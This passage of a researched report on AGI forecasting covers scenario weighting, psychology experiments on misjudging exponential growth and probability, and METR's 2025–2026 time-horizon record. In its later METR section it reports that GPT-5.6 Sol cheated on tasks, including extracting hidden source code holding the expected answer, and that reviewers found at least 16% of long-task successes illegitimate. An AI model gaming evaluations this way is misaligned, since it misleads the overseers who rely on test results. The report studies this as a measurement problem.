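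The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI and a median year of 2050, conditional on AGI happening. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and the unconditional median year is in the late 2050s. The institute's heading, that experts' median forecast is for AGI by 2050, makes AGI sound several years closer than that.

### Planning without agreed odds

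RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the whole field in April 2026 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which discusses scenarios alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction. The researchers found that forecasts of AGI had moved earlier whichever method people used, and they regard this agreement as strengthening the signal. They also warn that almost none of these forecasts have come due, so nobody knows how well calibrated the methods are.

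Surveys and simulations are less independent than they look. One LEAP panelist justified choosing the moderate scenario by extending METR's time-horizon trend, which several of the simulations also use. Survey results based on this reasoning will be correlated with those simulations, and both will be wrong if the trend does not continue.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than debate precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend focusing on plausible, high-impact scenarios that lack preparation. They also advise planners to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

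This advice is sensible for choosing which plans to write, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on each. Planners who spend more on one scenario than another are giving it more weight, even if they don't describe it that way. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a judgement that its probability is above some minimum. Sarma and colleagues still see some role for probabilities. They want forecasters to estimate how the outlook would change under different policies, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a given decision would make it 10% or 30%.

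### Reading scenarios that have no weights

Governments publish AI scenarios to help policymakers plan. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, includes a "Take-Off" scenario in which the economy grows strongly while many people lose their jobs and developers neglect safety. The report rates this scenario on six scales, including capability, security and international cooperation, but these ratings don't estimate how likely the scenario is.

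Some authors use scenarios for purposes other than forecasting. The think tank CFG chose its scenarios for their relevance to policy rather than their likelihood. Burtsev uses simulated scenarios to compare mechanisms and to find out which measurements could distinguish between them.

Suppose an official body publishes four scenarios for 2030 without weights, and AI automates most office work in one of them. Readers can infer that the body thinks this could happen, but not that it has a 25% chance. If no scenario deserves more than twice the weight of another, the chance is between 14% and 40%. If the limit is five times, the chance is between 6% and 63%. Reserving a 10% probability for futures outside the four scenarios widens the first range to between 13% and 46%.

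The design may entirely determine the proportion of scenarios of each type. CFG, for example, combined fast or gradual progress with one dominant developer or several. Anyone who writes one scenario for each combination will have two fast scenarios out of four, even if they consider fast progress very unlikely. Similarly, a scenario isn't the most probable one just because it falls in the middle of the range.

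The weights don't matter for a feature that all four scenarios share, or for a plan that works in all four, as long as the scenarios cover the realistic possibilities. The UK document also makes some general predictions, including that AI capabilities will keep increasing and that AI will probably work more autonomously by 2030.

Readers can also use new evidence without agreeing on the starting weights. If a result is three times as likely in the fast scenario as in the gradual one, then by Bayes' rule it triples every reader's odds of fast against gradual. If those are the only two scenarios, a reader who began at 50% for the fast one should move to 75%, and a reader who began at 10% should move to 25%.

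## Experiments on how people draw, divide and read possible futures

Every method so far relies on somebody's judgement to draw a curve, divide probability among scenarios or read a chart. Psychologists have tested all three tasks in controlled experiments since the 1970s, though very few used AI forecasts. Most participants were students or volunteers who predicted things like pollution, sales, epidemics or hurricanes, so the effects they showed may be larger or smaller in people who forecast AI.

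### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would take the index to about 22,000. Nine in ten participants predicted less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the answers in a formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

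α × e^(βb).

Here α is a general willingness to name large numbers, and β is the share of the true exponent that people take into account. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs.

When α is one, a β of 0.20 makes the doubling time look five times as long as it is. If the three-hour time horizon of April 2026 doubles every seven months, it will reach 167 hours in September 2029. Someone with a β of 0.20 would expect it to reach that length in 2043, and someone with a β of 0.04 would not expect it to do so this century.

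One critic suggested that people were fitting a polynomial, a simpler curve that also passes through all five numbers but rises less steeply afterwards. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* by showing 128 students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of a curve. If people fit polynomials, their forecasts should be higher when they see more points, but the students' forecasts were lower. For a series that runs from 3 to 148 and should continue to about 8,100, the formula fitted to their answers gives about 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers propose that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring points, which shrink as the points get closer together. A chart crowded with AI models might therefore make growth look slower than a chart with one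 model a year.

People do better with falling series than with rising ones. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students numbers that shrank exponentially, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students were accurate. The improvement was smaller with graphs. When 27 students judged which of two curves would reach the edge of a chart first, they chose the curve with the negative exponent 67% of the time, though both would reach it at the same time.

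A forecaster could invert the time horizon in the same way, by plotting how many pieces a 2,000-hour working year must be divided into for an AI to handle each one. A three-hour horizon means 667 pieces, a 167-hour horizon means 12, and a 2,000-hour horizon means one.

The way growth is described also affects people's estimates. *Intuition and exponential growth* compared two descriptions of a fast epidemic that would reach about a million cases. Of 115 people who read that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% underestimated the total, and the median answer was 15,000. Of 111 people who read that cases doubled every three days, 67% underestimated the total, and the median answer was 256,000. Stating a doubling time, as METR does, should therefore help, although most people who were given one still guessed too low.

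People also underestimate exponential growth when they look back at the recent past. In a March 2020 study reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

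Expertise only partly protects people from this bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of this research, notes that the bias appears even in people with advanced training in mathematics. People also usually don't notice it. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, an experiment that paid for good answers, participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

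### Logarithmic axes

METR's logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, which is easier to extend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential ones. A logarithmic axis reduced the error, and so did knowledge of mathematics.

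Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest epidemic, which grew by 31% a day on average, estimates from logarithmic charts were close to the right answer, while those from ordinary charts were much too low. For the three fastest, estimates were worst when an ordinary axis ran to 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, which squashed the data into the bottom of the chart. Extending a logarithmic axis made no difference. A chart that leaves room for ten-year horizons also squashes METR's early data, unless its axis is logarithmic.

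People also misread logarithmic charts. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth on an ordinary axis and overestimated it on a logarithmic one, though neither error was large. They also read the small tick marks on the logarithmic axis as if they were evenly spaced. Someone who makes that mistake on METR's chart would read the point halfway between one hour and ten as 5.5 hours, when it is 3.2. The difference is 0.8 of a doubling, or almost six months at a rate of one doubling every seven months.

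### Flattened trends and narrow ranges

People also tend to flatten steep trends. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) reports experiments in which participants saw 50 points of a company's sales or profits and clicked on a chart to predict the next eight. The first experiment, which analysed data from 662 people, used curves of different shapes. Participants' predictions were too low for accelerating curves and too high for curves that were levelling off. Both errors were larger when the data were noisier.

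In the second experiment, participants forecast how straight lines would continue, and the most accurate earned a bonus. The 243 people in the analysis continued steep lines too shallowly and shallow lines too steeply. People who had mostly seen shallow lines also continued a given line less steeply than people who had mostly seen steep ones.

Harvey and Reimers then showed each person a single series to test whether the mixture of lines caused the whole effect. In that analysis of 965 people, the forecasts still flattened straight and accelerating series, and still showed a weaker tendency to steepen series that were levelling off. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people learn from everyday life what growth typically looks like, which is that it eventually slows, and pull their forecasts towards that pattern.

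Expecting a trend to flatten is often sensible. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* tested a statistical method that flattens erratic trends. On 1,001 real series, it forecast better than methods that assumed the trend would continue in a straight line, especially at long horizons. A forecaster who draws AI progress slowing down may therefore be using good general knowledge, but the experiments cannot show whether AI is a typical case or an exception.

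Harvey and Reimers measured steepness in pixels. If people react to steepness on the screen, a chart's shape could affect their forecasts, because the same METR trend looks steeper on a narrower chart. This gives some experimental support to the commenters who worried about dynomight's axes.

The spread of the curves can be wrong even if their centre is right. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for ranges that they were, for example, 80% sure contained the answer to a factual question. The ranges contained it much less often than that, and some were only 40% as wide as they should have been. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, 350 business students forecast 18 data series. They did not widen their ranges enough when a series was more random.

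Ranges that are too narrow matter most for early and late dates. Suppose a forecaster's crossing years follow a bell curve centred on 2036 with a standard deviation of three years. The chance of a crossing by 2030 is then about 2%. If the standard deviation should have been six years, that chance is about 16%, and the chance of no crossing by 2042 also rises from about 2% to 16%.

| Error | Where it occurs | Effect on drawn capability curves |
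|---|---|---|
| Underestimating exponential growth | Mainly ordinary axes | Crossings too late |
| Overestimating growth | Logarithmic axes, in one experiment | Crossings somewhat too early |
| Flattening steep trends | Ordinary axes; untested on logarithmic ones | Crossings too late, if the trend really continues |
| Steepening shallow trends | As above | Slow curves cross too early |
| Ranges too narrow | Numerical estimates | Too few very early and very late crossings |

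These findings conflict for logarithmic charts. Ciccione and colleagues found that people extrapolate straight lines with almost no bias, Harvey and Reimers found that people flatten steep ones, and *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people overestimate. The fifty curves dynomight drew fell below METR's trend. Flattening could explain this, but dynomight also had a reason to expect a slowdown, since companies might stop increasing their spending on training. We can't tell these explanations apart from the curves alone.

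### A more detailed story can seem more likely

Adding a detail to a prediction can make it more convincing, but never more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second outcome can't happen without the first, yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, at 0.47% against 0.14%.

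Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. It affects written AI scenarios in particular, because a plausible chain of causes makes the ending easier to believe, even though each added cause makes the whole story less likely.

Thinking in numbers of cases reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In a group of 147 people, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When 117 others estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% did. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about this effect, tested it together in 2001 with Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter. They found that asking for frequencies did not reliably remove the error.

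Counting trajectories keeps a forecaster from rating "progress stalls and then reaches the milestone by 2035" as more likely than "progress reaches the milestone by 2035", because every curve in the first group is also in the second. The count still depends on which curves the forecaster thought to draw, and a vivid story may bring several similar curves to mind.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers tested how wording affects AI forecasts. It asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others, chosen at random, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The aggregate 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Because occupations are made up of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap is larger than most disagreements between forecasters in the field.

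### Listing cases separately

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994), offers an account of why descriptions matter. It says that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

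When a description lists several cases, each one reminds people of evidence they would otherwise overlook, so the support for the individual cases tends to add up to more than the support for the whole.

Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students about the causes of death of Americans. On average, students attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes. Those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total was 32% when judged as a single category and 53% when judged separately.

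The same thing can happen when people divide up time. In 1995 Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 52 doctors the same description of a patient. Each doctor estimated the chance of one outcome: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, death within ten years, or survival beyond that. One of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. Separate questions about a milestone arriving before 2030, in the 2030s, in the 2040s or later could produce a similar total. This can't happen if the chances come from counting how many curves in a single set have reached the milestone by each date.

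Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing examples of a category can lower rather than raise its judged probability when the examples are unusual, such as rare causes of death, apparently because they draw attention away from the common ones. An AI scenario exercise that illustrated fast progress only with strange stories could therefore make fast progress seem less likely.

### The pull towards equal shares

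The choice of categories affects the probabilities people give, even when these must add up to 100%. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen report five studies in which people divided probability among categories. The answers were biased towards an equal share for each category, whatever the categories were. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but experts in decision analysis still showed some.

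A simple formula shows how this could affect an AI forecast. Suppose a forecaster really believes that fast progress has a 20% chance, but the answer is 70% belief and 30% equal shares:

answer = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × share of the categories.

The 30% is an illustration, since the strength of the pull varies between people and subjects. The forecaster could treat fast progress as one category or divide it into three scenarios, based on whether it comes from larger training runs, a new method, or AI that automates AI research.

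| Categories offered | Fast share of the categories | Answer for fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fast; not fast | 1 of 2 | 29% |
| Three fast stories; not fast | 3 of 4 | 36.5% |
| Fast; three slower stories | 1 of 4 | 21.5% |

The belief is the same in every row, but the answer for fast progress ranges from 21.5% to 36.5%. Someone who drew the same number of curves for each story would put 75% on fast progress in the second case. LEAP's three scenarios may have had some effect of this kind. A forecaster can check for the problem by dividing the same future in two ways and comparing the totals.

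Leaving out categories also has a large effect. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, which included a branch for "all other problems". With the full diagram, people gave that branch about 8%. When the researchers removed several major branches, its share should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. A forecaster who reserves 10% for trajectories outside the set may be underestimating them in the same way.

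Imagining an outcome can also change how likely people think it is. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine that either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). But the effect may depend on how easy the outcome is to imagine. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, unfamiliar symptoms afterwards thought they were less likely to catch it.

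Drawing a curve is a mild form of imagining, so it could make futures that are easy to draw, such as a continuing trend, seem more likely than a sudden jump or a reversal. Nobody in these experiments drew capability curves, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Multiplying many steps

Breaking an event into steps that must all happen has the opposite effect to breaking it into alternative stories, because the forecaster multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used this approach for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and the two forecasters took this to include deployment on a large scale. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

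| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
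| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They say their framework could go wrong if it leaves out other routes to the same result, or if its probabilities don't properly take the earlier steps into account.

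People overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps will all happen, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this. In experiments that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance.

But the product is very sensitive to errors that all go in the same direction. If each of the ten estimates moved halfway to 100%, so that 16% became 58%, 60% became 80% and 95% became 97.5%, the product would rise from 0.4% to 12%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the probabilities needed for a product above 10% unreasonably high, but someone who underestimates how much success at one step raises the chance of success at the others could easily set all ten too low.

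Dependence between steps is hard to judge by intuition. If the two 70% steps, avoiding regulation and avoiding war, were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 49%. If both would happen in the same international crisis and neither would happen without it, the chance would be 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted for such links. They expected progress towards AGI to speed up the building of chip factories and power plants but also to raise the risk of war.

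Critics argued that the chain still required too many separate successes. One compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent bell-curve quantities is above average. Requiring each of the five to be above average gives 1 in 32, or 3%, but the real chance is 50%, because high values can offset low ones. In AI, better algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional and therefore allowed for this. Their estimate of running costs combines a wide range of software requirements with a range of hardware progress, so the objection is weaker for that step than for the chain as a whole.

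Leaving out alternative routes is a more serious problem. The same critic thought AI might first automate research and development, which would solve the remaining problems, including robotics. If that made fast learning and cheap robots certain, those two steps could be removed from the calculation, and the product would rise to 1.7%. Automated research would probably also raise the estimates for chips and running costs, increasing the product further.

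A set of trajectories can represent both problems. A trajectory in which AI automates research can take a different route from one in which it doesn't, and a war can affect several steps of the same trajectory at once. The forecaster still has to build those connections in, as Kwa's independently drawn parameters showed.

### Reading a bundle of lines

Meteorologists often show a hurricane forecast as a bundle of possible tracks, which resembles a chart of AI trajectories. Lace Padilla, Sarah Creem-Regehr and William Thompson studied these displays in *The Powerful Influence of Marks* (2020). Participants expected more damage at a place on one of the tracks than at a place between tracks. The tracks are only a sample of where the storm might go, so a place just beside a track is in almost as much danger as a place on it. Showing more tracks weakened the effect, as did explaining the display,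 though the explanation did not eliminate it.

A chart of capability curves could mislead people in the same way. In the ten-curve example, no curve crosses in 2036, so a reader who cares about that year may feel safe, even though the gap is there only because there are so few curves.

A shaded area avoids single lines but causes a different misunderstanding. In a 2017 study, Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Creem-Regehr compared bundles of tracks with the familiar cone, which widens as the forecast becomes less certain. People who saw the cone were more likely to think that the storm itself was growing.

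Another option is to animate the sampled outcomes, showing them one after another. Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar tested this in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (2015). People who watched the animations judged relationships between two or three uncertain quantities much more accurately than people who saw error bars or violin plots. For most questions about a single quantity, the displays worked about equally well. Animation might therefore help readers judge which of two AI milestones will come first, but add little when they estimate the date of a single milestone.

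Alex Kale and colleagues extended the test to time series in 2019. Participants decided which of two underlying trends had produced a set of data, using animations, error bars or a static bundle of lines. Those who used the animations could identify the right trend from weaker evidence than the others could. Like the animations, dynomight's tool shows one curve at a time, but it shows them to the person drawing.

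Watching animations takes patience, and readers who watch only briefly can miss rare outcomes. If 10% of the curves cross by 2028, a reader who watches 20 randomly chosen curves has a 12% chance of seeing none that do.

For a single date, a static display with dots that people can count may be enough. In 2016, Matthew Kay and colleagues tested displays of predicted bus arrival times. In one, each dot stood for an equal share of the probability, or 5% each if there were 20 dots. People's probability estimates varied less with these dots than with a smooth curve. The ten crossing years could be shown the same way, with eight dots along a line of dates and two in a box marked "after 2050".

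## What happened after the forecasts were made

Most of the milestones in these forecasts are still in the future, so nobody can score those predictions yet. But a curve that reaches a milestone in 2033 also gives values for 2025 and 2026, which forecasters can compare with what happened. METR's time horizon provides the most useful record for this comparison.

### The record from 2025 to 2026

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The mid-2025 readings below come from tdo, and those from November 2025 to April 2026 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file. The last row comes from METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Brackets show 95% intervals.

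| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (older tasks) | February 2025 | about 50 min | 15 min |
| o3 (older tasks) | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 (older tasks) | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
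| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 h | none given |

In 14 months, the best 50% horizon doubled more than four times, and the best 80% horizon doubled between three and four times. METR's own fit, which uses all the leading models since 2023, gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. Models can rank differently at the two success rates. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon.

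METR revised some of its horizon estimates after publishing them. It originally put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Its current figure, on the enlarged task suite, is 49 minutes, although the 50% horizon has hardly changed. For Opus 4.6, METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to 12 after correcting a statistical mistake in March. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models on the new suite, most results fell within the original intervals, but those intervals were wide.

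In METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Which curves came closest

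METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, was too slow. It would have taken the 50% horizon from 50 minutes to three hours and 20 minutes by April 2026. The measured horizon was 17.4 hours, about five times as long, and even the lower end of its interval was more than twice the forecast. The original trend would not have reached 17.4 hours until September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, so the forecast that failed was the simple extension of the 2019–2025 average. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also used that trend to predict that within five years, by 2030, AI agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

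Dynomight's fifty curves started from an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes in mid-2025. The median date for reaching a one-month horizon was 2033, and steady growth to that point would have put the horizon at only 40 minutes in April 2026. About five of the fifty curves reached one month by September 2028. Steady growth to that date would have put the horizon at about 1.6 hours in April 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours.

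The change of task suite may account for much of that last gap. If the new suite raised Mythos Preview's 80% horizon by the same proportion as Opus 4.5's, the horizon would have been about 1.7 hours on the older tasks, almost exactly on the steady path for the fastest tenth of the curves. One model is a weak basis for a conversion, but ignoring the change means comparing two different scales. Mythos Preview's result also doesn't rule out all the slower-looking curves, since some may have started flat and turned upwards later.

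The *AI 2027* forecast produced more than one curve. In August 2025, β-redex, a commenter on tdo's page, read the chart published with the story as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours for the end of 2025. The best model at the end of that year had a horizon of 66 minutes, and Mythos Preview was still below four hours the following April. Another commenter, Aaron Staley, pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, was about 75%, while the story predicted 85% by the end of August.

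But that chart contained a coding error, and the simulation's central paths were much more accurate. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the 15-minute horizon of April 2025 grows in a year to 1.6 hours on the exponential path and 1.9 hours on the superexponential one, not counting any speedup from AI's help with research. The measured horizon was 3.1 hours, or about 1.7 on the older tasks. The simulation's doubling time was therefore a good choice. But the two paths differ by only a quarter of a doubling after a year, far less than the measurement error, so the measurement can't show whether growth is superexponential.

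### Reweighting with one reading

Suppose that in June 2025 a forecaster had three curves for the 80% horizon, all starting at 20 minutes. The horizon doubled every ten months on the first curve, every seven on the second and every four on the third, and the forecaster gave them weights of 50%, 40% and 10%. By April 2026 the curves had reached 40 minutes, 54 minutes and 1.9 hours.

METR's interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Bayes' rule then gives these new weights:

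| Treatment of the April 2026 reading | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before the reading | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Accept 3.1 hours and its interval | under 1% | 3% | 97% |
| Convert it to the older tasks (1.7 hours) | 9% | 42% | 48% |
| Convert it and double the standard error | 37% | 46% | 17% |

Only the fastest curve reaches a horizon of 167 hours (one working month) by the end of 2028. The chance of a one-month horizon by then therefore rises from 10% to 97%, 48% or 17%, depending on decisions unrelated to AI's abilities.

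There are good reasons to use a larger standard error than METR's. METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in measuring one model, and leaves out error in the 20-minute starting point and chance variation in release dates. If the true doubling time is four months, a model released two months late puts the record half a doubling behind. A standard error of one doubling seems more sensible than half a doubling, and still gives a modest shift towards fast growth.

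Several more readings would help, but not as much as the same number of independent tests. Every model on the enlarged suite is tested on the same long tasks, so an error in the estimated length of those tasks affects all the readings.

### A forecast that outgrew its measure

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors were discussed earlier and who now works at METR, published a forecast of the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. The best at the time was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

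Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks with a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low, and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The 12-hour estimate alone could not have justified this, because its interval, from about five hours to over 60, included Cotra's entire original range. Cotra gave more weight to what Opus 4.6 and other agents had done. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and other agents had completed tightly specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

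Lee explains that measuring a horizon requires some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Once a model succeeds on many of the longest tasks, there is little left to set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

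Cheating caused a bigger problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's report gives three estimates of the 50% horizon:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
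| Discard them | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. The highest figure is the easiest to reject because it comes from counting cheating as success, and cheating does not show that a model can do the task. Choosing between the other two is harder. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

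The 11.3-hour estimate is below Cotra's 20th percentile, and the 71-hour estimate is well above the 80th. If the threshold were a 40-hour working week, a forecaster could record either a crossing in June 2026 or no crossing yet, depending on how they treat cheating. Whether a threshold of 167 hours at 50% success has been crossed also depends on this choice. The original METR trend put that crossing between late 2028 and early 2031.

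The problem extends beyond Sol. Metavert cites a METR risk report from May 2026 in which reviewers re-examined successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

### What the reanalyses change

The statistical reanalyses published in October and November 2026 point to problems that would remain even if no model cheated. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. At METR's current estimate of how fast horizons are growing, an increase of that size would mean crossing a given threshold about one and a half to two and a half months earlier.

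The doubling time hardly changed, but ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than the other testers would have needed. The longest horizons would then be underestimated, and the true growth would be faster than it looks.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two to 30 minutes. The leading horizon passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may come from measuring ability by task length. The growth since then is more impressive by comparison, because beyond 30 minutes longer tasks are harder.

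Other critics doubt that better statistics can fix the measure. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, unrepresentative sample of people drawn largely from its own circles. Both are good reasons not to read a horizon as the share of human work that AI can do, but they are weaker objections to the finding that successive models have improved quickly on the same tasks.

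Another difficulty with long horizons, according to Cotra, is that people can usually divide a long project into smaller pieces, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need to do it. That would change a model's measured horizon, and therefore the crossing year for every trajectory.

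A forecast also has to specify which models count. The May risk report estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but that companies' unreleased models had probably reached 16 hours or more. METR skips some releases, and a test usually takes at least one to two weeks. The first model to cross a threshold may therefore do so inside a company months before METR publishes a measurement, or METR may never measure it.

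### Faster benchmarks and slower work

Evidence from inside AI companies avoids some of these difficulties. METR had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes this as about two years' progress in one. For well-defined tasks, METR's overall estimate was a factor of about two, but possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

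METR estimated that AI's contribution to research accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz also places the finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which suggests that the scenario underestimated research speed, even though its chart overestimated how fast time horizons would grow.

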